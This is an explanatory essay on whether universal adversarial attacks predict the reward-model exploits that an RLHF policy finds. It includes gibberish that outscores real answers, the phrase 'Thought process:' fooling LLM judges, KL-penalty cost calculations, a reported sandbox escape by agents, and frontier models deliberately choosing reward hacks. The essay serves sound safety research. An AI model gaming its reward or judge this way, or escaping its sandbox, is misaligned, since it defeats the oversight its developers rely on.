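# Universal adversarial attacks as a guide to what one trained policy can exploit in a reward model

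## Why compare a trained policy with a universal attack?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models using a numerical reward based on people's opinions of sample answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) describes the classical version as having two steps. Developers first train a reward model, a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a score, on records of which responses people preferred. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts a second network, the policy, so that its responses earn higher scores. The policy is the language model that people will eventually use. It produces a probability distribution over possible responses to each prompt, using the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) for every prompt.

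Researchers have found some very strange flaws in reward models, but it is less clear whether a policy will find the same ones in training. A universal adversarial attack is a single change or piece of text that fools a network on most inputs. A policy may be in much the same position as an attacker searching for a universal attack, because it has to use one set of weights for every prompt.

### One prompt and its scores

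Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, scored responses to a prompt asking for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. They used Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model that ranked first on the public benchmark RewardBench 2. A story by OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 30.63. The score has no unit and is meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

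Now suppose that a policy in training writes four stories for this prompt, and that they score 20, 24, 28 and 32 (these numbers are invented). Group relative policy optimization, the algorithm that Zhang and colleagues used, turns each score R into an "advantage" A by comparing it with the rest of its group:

A = (R − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

The mean is 26 and the standard deviation is about 4.5, so the advantages are roughly −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. The algorithm then changes the weights to make the fourth story more probable and the first less probable. It repeats this for thousands of prompts, and every update changes the same weights.

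Some developers replace the reward model with a judge, a language model asked to grade the response. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied judges that read a question, a reference answer and the policy's response, then answer yes or no. The policy gets a reward of 1 for a yes and 0 for a no.

### When the score is wrong

The Skywork reward model gave another response to the story prompt a score of 43.75, well above GPT-5's. That response did not mention a girl or a dog. It consisted of strings such as "Enumeration", "Concat" and "BrowserAnimationModule", repeated many times and mixed with punctuation and scraps of several languages.

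If this response replaces the weakest story in the invented group, the mean rises to 31.9 and the standard deviation to 7.4. The gibberish gets an advantage of 1.6, and the advantage of the best real story drops from 1.3 to about 0.01. The update then pushes the policy strongly towards the gibberish and hardly at all towards the good story. The algorithm is still working correctly, since it raises the probability of whatever scores well.

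Reward hacking is when a policy raises the measured reward without doing what the designers wanted the reward to measure. Researchers at Anthropic define it as "taking actions which achieve high reward despite violating the intent of a request". The problem is older than chatbots. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent in a boat-racing game that got a high score by going the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats, without ever finishing the race. In RLHF, the usual symptom is that the reward model's score keeps rising while the true quality of the responses levels off or falls.

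The gibberish is also a kind of adversarial example. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes adversarial examples as specially prepared data that looks ordinary to people but that a machine learning model treats very differently, such as a photograph of a bird with a faint pattern over it that an image classifier labels as something else. "BrowserAnimationModule" repeated forty times doesn't look ordinary, so for reward models the term has to cover any input that a person or process has picked because the network gets it badly wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if one network has to maximize a utility function that another network has learned, it has an incentive to find and exploit the errors in that function, much as an adversarial example does.

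A reward model has such errors because it learns from a limited set of examples that people have labelled, and *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) points out that these cannot cover the full range of responses a model might produce. Outside what the examples cover, the score is a guess, though usually a sensible one. When Zhang and colleagues fed the Skywork model random strings of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), the mean score was −3.42, and no string scored higher than GPT-5's answer. High-scoring gibberish is rare, so finding it requires a search.

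### Three ways to search

The most direct way to search for flaws in a reward model is to attack one input at a time. The attacker fixes a story prompt and tries responses, keeping whatever raises the score, until the score stops rising. The attacker then starts again with the next prompt. This is called a per-input attack, and it can exploit a flaw that exists for only one prompt.

A universal attack is a fixed text that an attacker finds once and reuses on every input. Zhao and colleagues found several by accident. In one of their training runs, the policy collapsed into stock openers such as "Solution" and "Thought process:", with no reasoning after them, because the judge kept accepting them. When they tested "Thought process:" on its own as the whole response, the same judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, accepted it for 67% of the questions in a dataset that spans many subjects. GPT-4o accepted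 it for about 29% of them and Claude 4 for 0.5%, so a phrase that works on most questions with one judge can still fail with another.

In an amortized attack, the attacker trains a network that outputs an attack for each new input, without a fresh search. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* contrasts direct optimizers, which work out the best answer to each new problem as it arises, with amortized ones, which learn a mapping from problems to answers. Learning the mapping takes a lot of computation, but each later use takes little, so the initial computation is spread over many uses. The essay counts policy-gradient methods, the family of algorithms behind most RLHF, as amortized.

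Zhang and colleagues ran an attack of this third kind. They trained one policy on 10,000 prompts, using only the reward model's scores, and then had it write eight responses to each of 100 test prompts. All 800 scored higher than GPT-5's answers to the same prompts. But they had switched off the KL penalty, a training term that normally keeps a policy's output distribution close to that of a reference model, so the result shows what training can find without that restraint. The 100% success rate also does not show whether the policy learned one string that works everywhere or a different string for each prompt, which makes a large difference to the comparison with universal attacks.

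An ordinary policy in RLHF has the form of an amortized attack, because its output can depend on the prompt. A universal attack is the special case where the output does not depend on the prompt.

### The worry about reward models

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the AI safety nonprofit FAR AI, observes that most plans for making an AI system safe rely on other AI systems to train or check it. It calls the first the main system and the others helpers, so a reward model is a helper. It argues that every contemporary machine learning system that does something non-trivial is open to attack, including helpers, so a plan fails if the main system comes to exploit its helper. It then rates several plans by the main system's ability and incentive to exploit the helper.

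| Plan | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight (AI systems help people judge work that is hard to judge) | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning (the system copies demonstrations) | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitative iterated distillation and amplification (an imitator improves by consulting copies of itself) | High | Low | Medium |
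| Auditing tools (helpers that test a system and do not train it) | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The incentive is high in the first row because the helper's output is the training signal. FAR AI's essay argues that exploiting the helper is therefore part of the main system's objective, and that this is why reward hacking turns up everywhere. The incentive is lower in imitation learning because the system only has to match a set of demonstrations. The closest equivalent to reward hacking there would be overfitting to the demonstrations.

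The main system's ability to exploit the helper is a separate matter that, according to the essay, depends on the computing power available for finding an exploit and on how much the system can learn about the helper, from a rough idea of how it works to full access to its weights. The "adversary" may be, in the essay's words, "a relatively stupid optimization process like SGD", so it doesn't need to plot deliberately. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the standard procedure for adjusting a network's weights in small steps that improve the objective. The adversary in the worked example above was of this kind.

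FAR AI calls the ratings subjective, and much of the evidence for the "Medium" comes from image classifiers. DiffPure, a strong defence, classifies 74% of ordinary test images correctly, but only 43% once an attacker may add a small perturbation to each image. That is a per-input result, since every image gets its own perturbation. FAR AI's researchers also trained a policy to play against KataGo, a superhuman Go program. It won 97% of its games, and training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. This attack is closer to a policy in RLHF than the image attacks are, because a single network with one set of weights played every game. But KataGo is an opponent in a game and doesn't score text. Neither result directly measures what a policy will do to a reward model, and the essay does not discuss whether sharing weights across prompts limits a policy's ability to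 exploit one.

### The claim and what would test it

The claim under test is that universal attacks are a better guide than per-input attacks to the exploits that training will find. A policy has to use the same weights on every prompt, so per-input attacks overstate those exploits.

In the training set-up of Zhang and colleagues, the policy generates eight responses to each of 10,000 prompts per pass, or 80,000 in total. A trick that works on only one prompt therefore has eight chances to earn reward in a pass, while one that works on every prompt has 80,000. Even if the policy finds both, training reinforces the universal trick far more often, and an update that favours the single-prompt trick may disturb how the policy answers other prompts. A per-input search has neither problem because it handles each prompt separately.

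The attacking policy in that experiment started from Llama-3.1-8B, a network with about eight billion weights, which is large enough to behave differently on different prompts. Although it uses the same weights for every prompt, it might still learn a general rule for building an exploit out of whatever prompt it sees.

The first half of the claim could therefore be right and the second half wrong. Per-input attacks might overstate what training finds while universal attacks understate it, with the truth at the level of amortized attacks. The first half depends on the amortization gap, which is the score lost when one trained network replaces the best separate search on each input. If the gap is large, the first half looks right. If it is small, a policy can do nearly everything a per-input attacker can, and the worry in its strong form stands. Testing the second half requires measuring how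 much better a trained attacker does than the best fixed text. A reward model that resists every fixed text but that a trained policy can still exploit badly would be strong evidence against the second half.

The collapse that Zhao and colleagues saw in a real training run also fits the claim well, because the policy ended up with phrases that an attacker could have pasted under any question. So does a case in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), where a reward model had learned to give high scores to responses that contained apologies. The policy kept exploiting this until the training run collapsed, and an apology can go into a response to nearly any prompt. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) is harder to relate to the claim. It tested process reward models, which score the steps of a piece of reasoning, with simple changes to the input, gradient-based attacks and reinforcement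 learning, and found different weaknesses with each. That supports caution about predicting the results of one kind of attack from another, but it doesn't favor universal attacks over other kinds.

If a per-input search finds an exploit that a trained policy never uses, that alone doesn't show that the shared weights are the reason. The policy may never have produced that response during training, and so never been rewarded for it. The KL penalty may have outweighed the reward, or developers may have removed the flaw by updating the reward model during training. A fair test has to hold these factors fixed and vary only whether one network must serve all the prompts.

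The word "universal" is also ambiguous. It could describe any strategy that recurs across tasks, or only a fixed text or change that works on most inputs. Experiments on universal attacks have measured the narrower kind. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) separates idiosyncratic hacks, such as a peculiar sequence of moves in an Atari game, from hacks that generalize, and puts the recent behaviour of frontier models in the second group. Its main example is the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently in search of answers to their tasks. Such an agent follows a strategy that could work on many tasks, but its actions will differ from one task to the next. If any recurring strategy counts as a universal attack, almost no reward hack could be evidence against the claim.

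Agents of this kind raise a further difficulty because they can search for exploits at run time. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* describes recent models that reason about how their work will be evaluated and then deliberately choose a hack, often in several steps. Such a model still has one set of weights, but it does part of the search for an exploit while working on a single task. In this respect it resembles the per-input attacker that the claim excludes.

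## How does one policy's problem differ from a universal attack and from a separate attack on each input?

Write r(x, y) for the score that a reward model gives to a response y on a prompt x. Let π stand for a policy, y₀(x) for the ordinary response that some reference model writes, and e for a universal attacker's one fixed edit to that response, such as a phrase to append. The best average scores within reach of a per-input attacker, a policy and a universal attacker are:

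Per-input value = average over x of [ max over y of r(x, y) ]

Policy value = max over π of [ average over x, with y drawn from π, of r(x, y) ]

Universal value = max over e of [ average over x of r(x, e(y₀(x))) ]

In the first line the maximum sits inside the average, so every prompt gets its own best response. In the other two it sits outside, and one choice has to serve every prompt. Under fairly mild conditions the values come in a fixed order:

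universal value ≤ policy value ≤ per-input value

The right-hand inequality holds because a policy's average score on a prompt can't exceed the highest possible score for that prompt. The left-hand inequality holds because a policy could write the ordinary response and then make the best fixed edit. That policy earns the universal value, so the best policy earns at least as much.

The three can be compared only if they choose from the same allowed responses. If a universal attacker may append 500 tokens and the policy has to stop after 100, the attacker may well get a higher reward. The policy network must also be able to make the attack's fixed edit on every prompt, and the edit must be to the response. Many universal attacks on language models add text to the prompt, which a policy in RLHF doesn't control, so their success rates don't give a lower bound on the reward a policy can get.

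In tests by Zhao and colleagues, a judge that gives a reward of 1 or 0 accepted the bare response "Thought process:" for 67% of questions. The best policy for the full set of questions therefore gets an average reward of at least 0.67, and no policy can get more than 1. The ordering doesn't determine where in that range the best policy falls.

### An illustration with vectors

Where one policy's problem lies between a universal attack and a separate attack on each input depends on how much the exploits for different inputs have in common, and on how much of the part they don't share a network can predict. A small linear example with invented numbers shows both effects.

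Suppose an attacker can add a vector v of length at most 1 to each input x, which raises the score by g(x)·v, where g(x) points in the direction that raises the score fastest on x. Suppose also that g(x) = s + u(x). The shared part s is the same for every input and has length 3. The input-specific part u(x) has length 4, is at right angles to s, and averages to zero over the inputs.

A universal attacker has to use the same v on every input, so the input-specific parts cancel out. Its best v points along s and gains 3. A per-input attacker points v along g(x), which has length √(3² + 4²) = 5, and gains 5 on every input.

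For the policy, let s be (3, 0, 0) and let u(x) be (0, ±2.83, ±2.83), with the four combinations of signs equally common. Suppose a network can predict the sign of the second coordinate from the input but cannot predict the third sign at all. Its best direction is then (3, ±2.83, 0). This uses half of the squared length of u(x) and gives a gain of √(9 + 8) = √17, or about 4.1.

More generally, if the policy can predict an orthogonal component that accounts for a fraction f of the squared length of u(x), it gains √(|s|² + f·|u|²). The right-hand column below keeps the per-input gain at 5 but makes the shared part much smaller.

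| Fraction of the input-specific part that the policy can predict | Gain if the shared part has length 3 and the specific part 4 | Gain if the shared part has length 1 and the specific part 4.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (same as the universal attack) | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.25 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| 0.75 | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| 1 (same as the per-input attack) | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The universal attack is a decent guide to the policy in the middle column but a very poor one in the right-hand column, where a policy that can predict only a quarter of the input-specific part already gains more than twice as much as the universal attack. If a universal attack gains little, that is therefore weak evidence that a policy will find little to exploit. Real reward models aren't linear, and a policy produces text, which one can't change by adding a small vector, so the example shows only what one would need to measure.

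### The amortization gap

The policy's problem has a literature of its own outside AI safety. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, considers someone who has to solve many similar problems, one for each "context" x. Solving them separately means finding, for each x, the y that minimizes a cost f(y; x). The amortized approach trains one network ŷ to predict the solution from the context. In what Amos calls objective-based learning, the training picks the network's weights θ as follows:

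minimize over θ: average over x of f(ŷ(x); x)

If the cost is minus the reward, this matches the policy's objective from the start of the section, provided the policy always gives the same response to the same prompt. Amos makes this connection for reinforcement learning in general, where a policy learns to predict the highest-value action in each state.

Both kinds of attack can be described as training a network that ignores its input and outputs its own parameters. Amos points out that with only one context, this training amounts to ordinary optimization of a single problem, which is a per-input attack. Training over the full range of contexts gives a universal attack.

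People amortize mainly for speed. In one of Amos's examples, a trained network solves a batch of 1,024 problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality takes 8 seconds. The drawback is the amortization gap, which was 5 − 4.1, or about 0.9, in the vector example.

Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, measured this gap in variational autoencoders that model images. These contain an encoder network that reads an image and outputs a probability distribution over the hidden variables that could have produced it. A better distribution gives a higher value of an objective measured in nats (units of natural logarithm). The researchers first recorded the value for the encoder's distribution. They then discarded that distribution and optimized a new one from scratch for each image until the value stopped improving.

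For the standard version of the model, the separate searches outperformed the encoder by 1.3 nats on handwritten digits, 4.2 on pictures of clothing and 37.5 on simplified colour photographs, so the gap was larger for harder images. Larger encoders reduced the first two gaps to 1.1 and 3.1. All of these images came from the training set, so the encoder did worse than the separate searches even on inputs it had already seen.

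That is evidence that sharing weights across inputs leads to worse solutions, but it doesn't show how much reward a policy trained against a reward model would lose. These encoders are tiny next to a language model, and a loss measured in nats of image likelihood can't be converted into reward. Amos writes that amortization works best when the solution depends predictably on the context, the contexts don't vary too widely, and the solution has no more than some thousands of dimensions. Open-ended answers to arbitrary prompts don't comfortably meet any of these conditions, which suggests that the gap for text is large.

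Still, related problems often share a structure that a network can learn once. Mittal, Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Amortized Inference*, give the example of predicting how objects move on different planets. The laws of motion stay the same and only the strength of gravity changes, so a learner that knows the laws needs very little information about a new planet. Similarly, a reward model might have one general weakness that a policy can exploit with a small adjustment for each prompt. If so, the policy's value would be close to the per-input value and well above the universal one.

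One complication in measuring the gap is that the ordering concerns the best possible per-input response, which a real per-input search may not find. Amos suggests that on some problems a gradient-based search started from scratch may do badly while an amortized network does well, because the network can use what it learned from other problems. If the per-input attack is weak, the measured gap could therefore be zero or less even if shared weights do limit the policy.

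The gap on training prompts can also differ from the gap on new ones. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) notes that a network family with too little capacity widens the gap in training, but argues that one with too much can hurt generalization, and it restricts capacity to prevent overfitting. A large policy could likewise memorize a different exploit for each training prompt, which would make the gap look small, and then have no similar exploit for a prompt it hasn't seen.

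### Why training can end below the universal value

The ordering compares the best policy with the best edit, and training may reach neither. The main obstacle is exploration, since reinforcement learning can only reward responses that the policy writes. If a string has ten tokens, each with probability 0.00001 under the starting model, the model writes it about once in 10⁵⁰ attempts. It would almost certainly never appear among the 80,000 responses per pass in the set-up of Zhang and colleagues, however high its score. A phrase with probability 0.02 would appear about 1,600 times. An attacker with access to the reward model's weights can avoid this obstacle by following the gradient of the score to a string that no language model would write by chance.

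Training can still reach unlikely text if the intermediate stages are also rewarded. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) compares reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses to a prompt and the one with the highest reward model score is kept. Best-of-n searches only close to the starting policy, whereas each step of reinforcement learning starts from where the previous step ended, so the policy can drift a long way. The gibberish that Zhang and colleagues' policy wrote presumably developed gradually in this way.

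A policy can also fall short of the universal value if its network is too small to attach an exact string reliably while still writing normal answers. For a short phrase, this seems unlikely to matter in a model with billions of weights. Gao and colleagues trained policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. They compared the score each policy was optimizing with a "gold" score from a larger reward model that stood in for human judgement, and took the gap as a sign of how far the policy had exploited the reward model. The gap was almost the same for both policies, so capacity probably wasn't the limit there.

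The remaining reason is the KL penalty, which changes the objective itself:

maximize over π: average over x of [ average reward of π on x − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ]

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the policy's responses, where π is the policy and π_ref is the reference model. The coefficient β sets how much reward is subtracted for each nat of divergence. In proximal policy optimization, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, developers apply this penalty when they calculate the reward, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains. A response therefore gets a lower reward if the policy is far more likely to write it than the reference model is.

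### What a fixed string costs

A policy could copy the reference model exactly, except that it always adds the same string. The two models would then assign equal probabilities to the rest of the response, so the log ratio of those probabilities would be zero. The string has probability 1 under the policy and some smaller probability p under the reference model, so it adds −log p nats to the log ratio, apart from a small correction for where each model would have stopped writing.

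The ten-token string adds 10 × 11.5, or about 115 nats, to the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. The phrase with p = 0.02 adds about 3.9. The amount depends on the text's probability at that point in the response. A reference model normally stops when it has finished its answer, so even an ordinary phrase may add many nats if the policy puts it at the end.

Image attacks usually have a fixed limit for each image, for instance a maximum change to any pixel, and the attacker can't use what one image leaves unused on another. A KL penalty instead applies to the average across prompts, with no cap on any single prompt. A policy that used the 115-nat string on 5% of prompts and behaved normally on the others would have an average KL of about 5.8 nats, not much more than if it used the low-KL phrase on every prompt.

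Whether an exploit is worth its price follows from the penalized objective. Suppose that an exploit has probability p under the reference model and scores Δ more than an ordinary response. If training reaches the optimum, the odds that the policy uses the exploit are

p / (1 − p) × exp(Δ / β)

The odds pass one to one when Δ is about β × (−log p). If β is 0.1, the more probable phrase has to raise the score by about 0.4, and the ten-token string by about 11.5. At that β, an extra half point of reward beyond the threshold multiplies the odds by about 150, so the switch is abrupt.

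The gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found scored about 13 points more than GPT-5's answer to the story prompt. If a ten-token string could achieve the same gain, the gain would outweigh a policy's KL penalty at β = 0.1 but not at β = 0.2. Longer gibberish might incur a smaller penalty than its length suggests if it is repetitive, since a language model that has just read the same odd word twenty times is quite likely to write it again.

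The penalty is larger for less likely text, whether or not the text is the same on every prompt. Using a different 3.9-nat phrase for each prompt incurs the same penalty as using one phrase throughout, so any pressure towards shared exploits has to come from the shared weights and from exploration. A universal string found by gradient search can thus be a poor guide to what a penalized policy will exploit, because the string works on every prompt but is too unlikely for the policy to use under the penalty. Universal attacks made of ordinary text, such as a stock opener or an apology, look much more relevant.

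Some evidence suggests that tight constraints favour simple, shared exploits. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* studies methods that train the policy on preference data without a separate reward model. In its experiments, policies with smaller models or smaller KL budgets relied more on simple features such as length. A policy can write longer answers to almost any prompt, so this strategy is close to universal, but a search for one best phrase would miss it because it is a general tendency rather than a fixed string.

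Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty let the policy reach a higher score from the reward model at a given KL, but didn't measurably improve the gold score at that KL. In effect, the penalty acted like early stopping. This is roughly what one would expect if the policy changes in whatever ways raise the measured reward most per nat of KL, exploits included, though the researchers warn that the result may be sensitive to their training settings. They also point out that a very small, well-aimed change can alter a policy's behaviour substantially while keeping the KL small.

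### Direct and amortized optimizers

Beren Millidge's essay *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* gives a more general reason to expect policies and per-input attackers to behave differently. A direct optimizer, such as a chess program that searches through possible moves, can depart arbitrarily far from anything it has done before, given enough computing power. Millidge argues that an amortized optimizer repeats and generalizes behaviour that earned reward in training, and doesn't aim at the reward on a new input. If that is right, any exploit a policy uses on a new prompt must extend exploits that earned reward on old ones. This is probably the best theoretical argument for treating a policy as close to a universal attacker.

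Millidge's essay compares direct and amortized optimizers in the limit of unlimited computing power, where the direct one finds the best solution and the amortized one only models the solutions in its data. A commenter objected that in reinforcement learning, extra computing power would mostly go into gathering more experience. With enough experience, the data would contain every outcome a direct optimizer could find, unless the exploration method ruled some out, and the policy would learn those outcomes too, closing the amortization gap. This seems correct in the limit, but how close a real training run comes to the limit depends on the exploit. A single pass over the prompts is plenty to find the phrase of probability 0.02, but no feasible amount of sampling would find the ten-token string.

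Another commenter doubted that modelling a distribution makes a system any safer, since almost any problem can be described that way, and moving the difficulty into the data doesn't remove it. In RLHF the difficulty does reappear in the data, because the policy generates its own data and the flawed reward model's scores determine which of it is reinforced.

Others questioned whether direct and amortized optimizers are separate categories. One argued that nobody knows what architecture a direct optimizer needs, so a network that looks amortized might search internally. The reply was that a network can learn rules of thumb that look like the pursuit of a goal without doing any search. Millidge accepts that a search could run across many steps of text generation, and a model that works this way is harder to treat as a universal attacker.

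Some designs fall between a single trained policy and a separate attack on each input. Amos calls a network "fully amortized" if it never uses the objective when solving a new problem, and "semi-amortized" if it does, usually by refining its answer over several steps. Mittal and colleagues propose models that improve a solution step by step as they read successive batches of examples. An ordinary RLHF policy is fully amortized because it can't check a draft against the reward model after training. Anything it has learned about the reward model's flaws must already be in its weights.

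One commenter suggested a practical comparison between the two kinds of optimizer: RLHF without a KL penalty on one side, and on the other, sampling many responses and keeping the one that the reward model scores highest. Gao and colleagues had already run essentially this experiment, with the penalty set to zero. They fitted the gold score as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, with constants α and β that differ between the two methods (this β has nothing to do with the penalty's):

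Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The different formulas are weak evidence for the commenter's view that direct and amortized optimizers exploit a reward model differently. Gao and colleagues caution against using KL to compare methods, because reinforcement learning uses far more KL to get the same amount of optimization. When they plotted the gold score against the reward model's own score, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the scores and later peaked at a higher gold score.

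On that measure, using one set of weights for every prompt did not make the policy behave noticeably better or worse than a separate search on each prompt. But best-of-n is a weak per-input attack. Its KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so even the largest run, with n = 60,000, reached only about 10 nats. Matching the 115 nats of the ten-token string would require an n of around 10⁵⁰.

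## What do universal image perturbations give up by using one change for every image?

Experiments on image classifiers can measure fairly directly what an attacker loses by using one change for every input. An experimenter can add the same small change to thousands of photographs and count how many get a new label, and can also find, for each photograph separately, the smallest change that gives it a new label. These experiments involve no policy, so they bear on reward hacking only by analogy. But they measure the gap between the universal value and the per-input value, and the best policy's value must lie between those two.

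Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, introduced the idea. They looked for a perturbation v, a list of numbers to add to an image's pixel values, that meets two conditions:

size of v ≤ ξ

probability, over natural images x, that x + v and x get different labels ≥ 1 − δ

Here ξ is the size limit and 1 − δ is the fooling rate the attacker wants. They measured size either as the largest change to any single pixel value, which they limited to 10 on a scale from 0 to 255, or as Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), which they limited to 2,000. The average image has a Euclidean length of about 50,000. People can barely see changes of either size.

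### How the 2016 algorithm builds one perturbation

The search needs a set of images and full access to the classifier. It starts with v = 0 and goes through the images one at a time:

1. Add the current v to the image. If the classifier's label changes, move on to the next image.
2. If the label stays the same, find the smallest extra change Δv that moves the image across the decision boundary, the surface where the classifier switches from one label to another.
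3. Add Δv to v.
4. If v now exceeds the size limit, replace it with the closest perturbation within the limit.

After each pass, the algorithm measures the fooling rate on the whole set, and it stops once the rate passes the target.

Step 2 is a per-input attack, so a universal perturbation is a sum of per-input attacks that have to share one size limit. An addition that fools the hundredth image can stop v from fooling the third, so the search may need several passes to find a v that fools most of them. A policy in training faces a similar constraint, because all its prompts share one set of weights. But step 2 computes the best small change for each image, whereas a policy-gradient update can only reinforce responses that the policy happened to write.

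### How often one perturbation worked

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran the search on 10,000 images from ImageNet, a public collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and tested the results on 50,000 images that the search had not used. These are the fooling rates for six classifiers at a maximum pixel change of 10:

| Classifier under attack | Images used in the search | New images | New images, same perturbation on the other five classifiers |
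|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.8% | 93.7% | 42.1–71.8% |
| CaffeNet | 93.1% | 93.3% | 39.9–74.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 85.4% | 84.0% | 45.5–50.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 80.8% | 78.9% | 39.2–46.2% |
| VGG-16 | 78.5% | 78.3% | 55.8–73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 77.8% | 53.6–73.5% |

The fooling rates on new images are within two percentage points of the rates on the images used in the search. With only 500 images, fewer than one per class, the search still found a perturbation that fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new images. If exploits of reward models behave the same way, a policy that learns a shared exploit on a few hundred prompts will also use it with some success on new prompts, and its reward on held-out prompts will be about as high as its reward in training.

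The new labels were unevenly spread over the 1,000 classes. For GoogLeNet, the researchers drew an arrow from one class to another whenever the perturbation moved most images of the first into the second. The arrows formed separate clusters, and in each cluster most of them led to a single label. The researchers suspect that these dominant labels occupy large regions of the space of images. The nearest equivalent in RLHF is the training run of Zhao and colleagues, where the policy came to begin its answers to very different questions with the same few stock phrases.

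When the researchers changed the order of the images, the search for GoogLeNet produced a different universal perturbation each time, and the cosine similarity between any two of five perturbations was at most 0.1. Two training runs against the same reward model could likewise end in different exploits.

### Why one perturbation fits so many images

On CaffeNet, a universal perturbation of length 2,000 fooled 85% of new images, while a random perturbation of the same length fooled 10%, so size alone doesn't explain these rates. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also tried an attack computed for one image and added to all the others, the sum of many per-image attacks, and the average image. At similar lengths, all three did much worse. Evidently, an exploit that works on one input doesn't automatically work on others, so the search has to select for exploits that do.

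Their explanation concerns the geometry of decision boundaries. Let r be the length of the smallest change that alters a given image's label, and d the number of pixel values. A random direction has only about 1/√d of its length along any particular line, so a random perturbation must be about √d times as long as r to cross the same boundary, which is about 20,000 for most ImageNet images. If the boundaries near different images faced in unrelated directions, a universal perturbation would need a similar length. A length of 2,000 was enough, so the boundaries must have directions in common.

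To test this, the researchers computed r for many images, rescaled each r to length 1 and made them the columns of a matrix. They used singular value decomposition to find the directions that account for most of the columns. The importance of successive directions fell off much faster than it does for random columns, so a fairly small set of directions accounts for much of r across images. The researchers then added a random perturbation of length 2,000, made only from the top 100 directions, to images they hadn't used in the calculation. It fooled the classifier on nearly 38% of them.

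A rough calculation suggests that 38% is about what the explanation predicts. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values, so √d is about 388 and the distance to the boundary is about 20,000/388, or 52. If boundaries were flat, a perturbation of length 2,000 would cross one whenever the cosine of its angle with r was above 52/2,000, or 0.026. A random direction among all 150,528 dimensions typically has a cosine with r of about 0.0026, a tenth of what is needed, but a random direction within a 100-dimensional space that contains r typically has a cosine of about 0.1, which is large enough. For half of the images, though, the perturbation points away from the boundary. If the cosines follow a normal distribution, about 40% of images cross. The near match with 38% must be partly luck, because real boundaries curve and the 100 directions don't contain every r completely.

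On these figures, a perturbation can fool the classifier on an image while having a cosine of only 0.026 with the best change for that image. So an exploit that works on most inputs doesn't imply that the best exploits for those inputs are similar. The calculation also shows that adapting even slightly to each input can help a lot. Under the same assumptions, an attacker who could correctly choose just the sign of the random perturbation for each image would fool the classifier on about 80% of images, twice the rate without that choice. A policy can also adapt to each input, since its output can depend on the prompt.

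### What a separate search for each image would gain

The same figures give an estimate of how much longer a universal perturbation has to be. A per-image attack needs a length of about 52, so the universal perturbation was about forty times as long. This estimate is loose because the √d rule holds only up to a constant factor, and because the 2016 algorithm doesn't look for the shortest universal perturbation, so a shorter one might also have fooled many images. Still, a per-image attack seems to need only a small fraction of the universal perturbation's length.

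Universal perturbations appear to give up much less if one instead gives both attackers the same budget and compares success rates. In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) attacked the ResNet-18 classifier with a maximum pixel change of 8, and also with a Euclidean limit of about 1,530 on the 2016 scale. Both limits are a little tighter than those of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. Per-image attacks succeeded on every image and universal attacks on only a fraction, although Park and colleagues aimed for a specific wrong label, which is harder than causing any change of label.

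That would put per-image attacks at 100% and the universal perturbations of 2016 at 78% to 94%. The comparison is rough because the results come from different classifiers, different tasks (ten broad classes against 1,000) and different definitions of success. The 2016 rates also came from an early search method. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on five classifiers at a maximum pixel change of 10. The average fooling rate was 82.46% for the 2016 method and 95.92% for the paper's own method. For each batch of images, the newer method first adjusts the classifier's weights slightly to improve its performance on the batch, then adjusts the images slightly to make them easier to classify, and only then improves the perturbation. The perturbation is therefore trained on a harder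 problem than the one it will be used on.

So most of the shortfall in 2016 came from a weak search, not from using one change for every image. Likewise, someone who attacks a reward model with a list of stock phrases and finds little may not have searched well enough. But the comparison uses the old classifiers, with AlexNet in place of CaffeNet, so the improvement is limited evidence about present-day networks.

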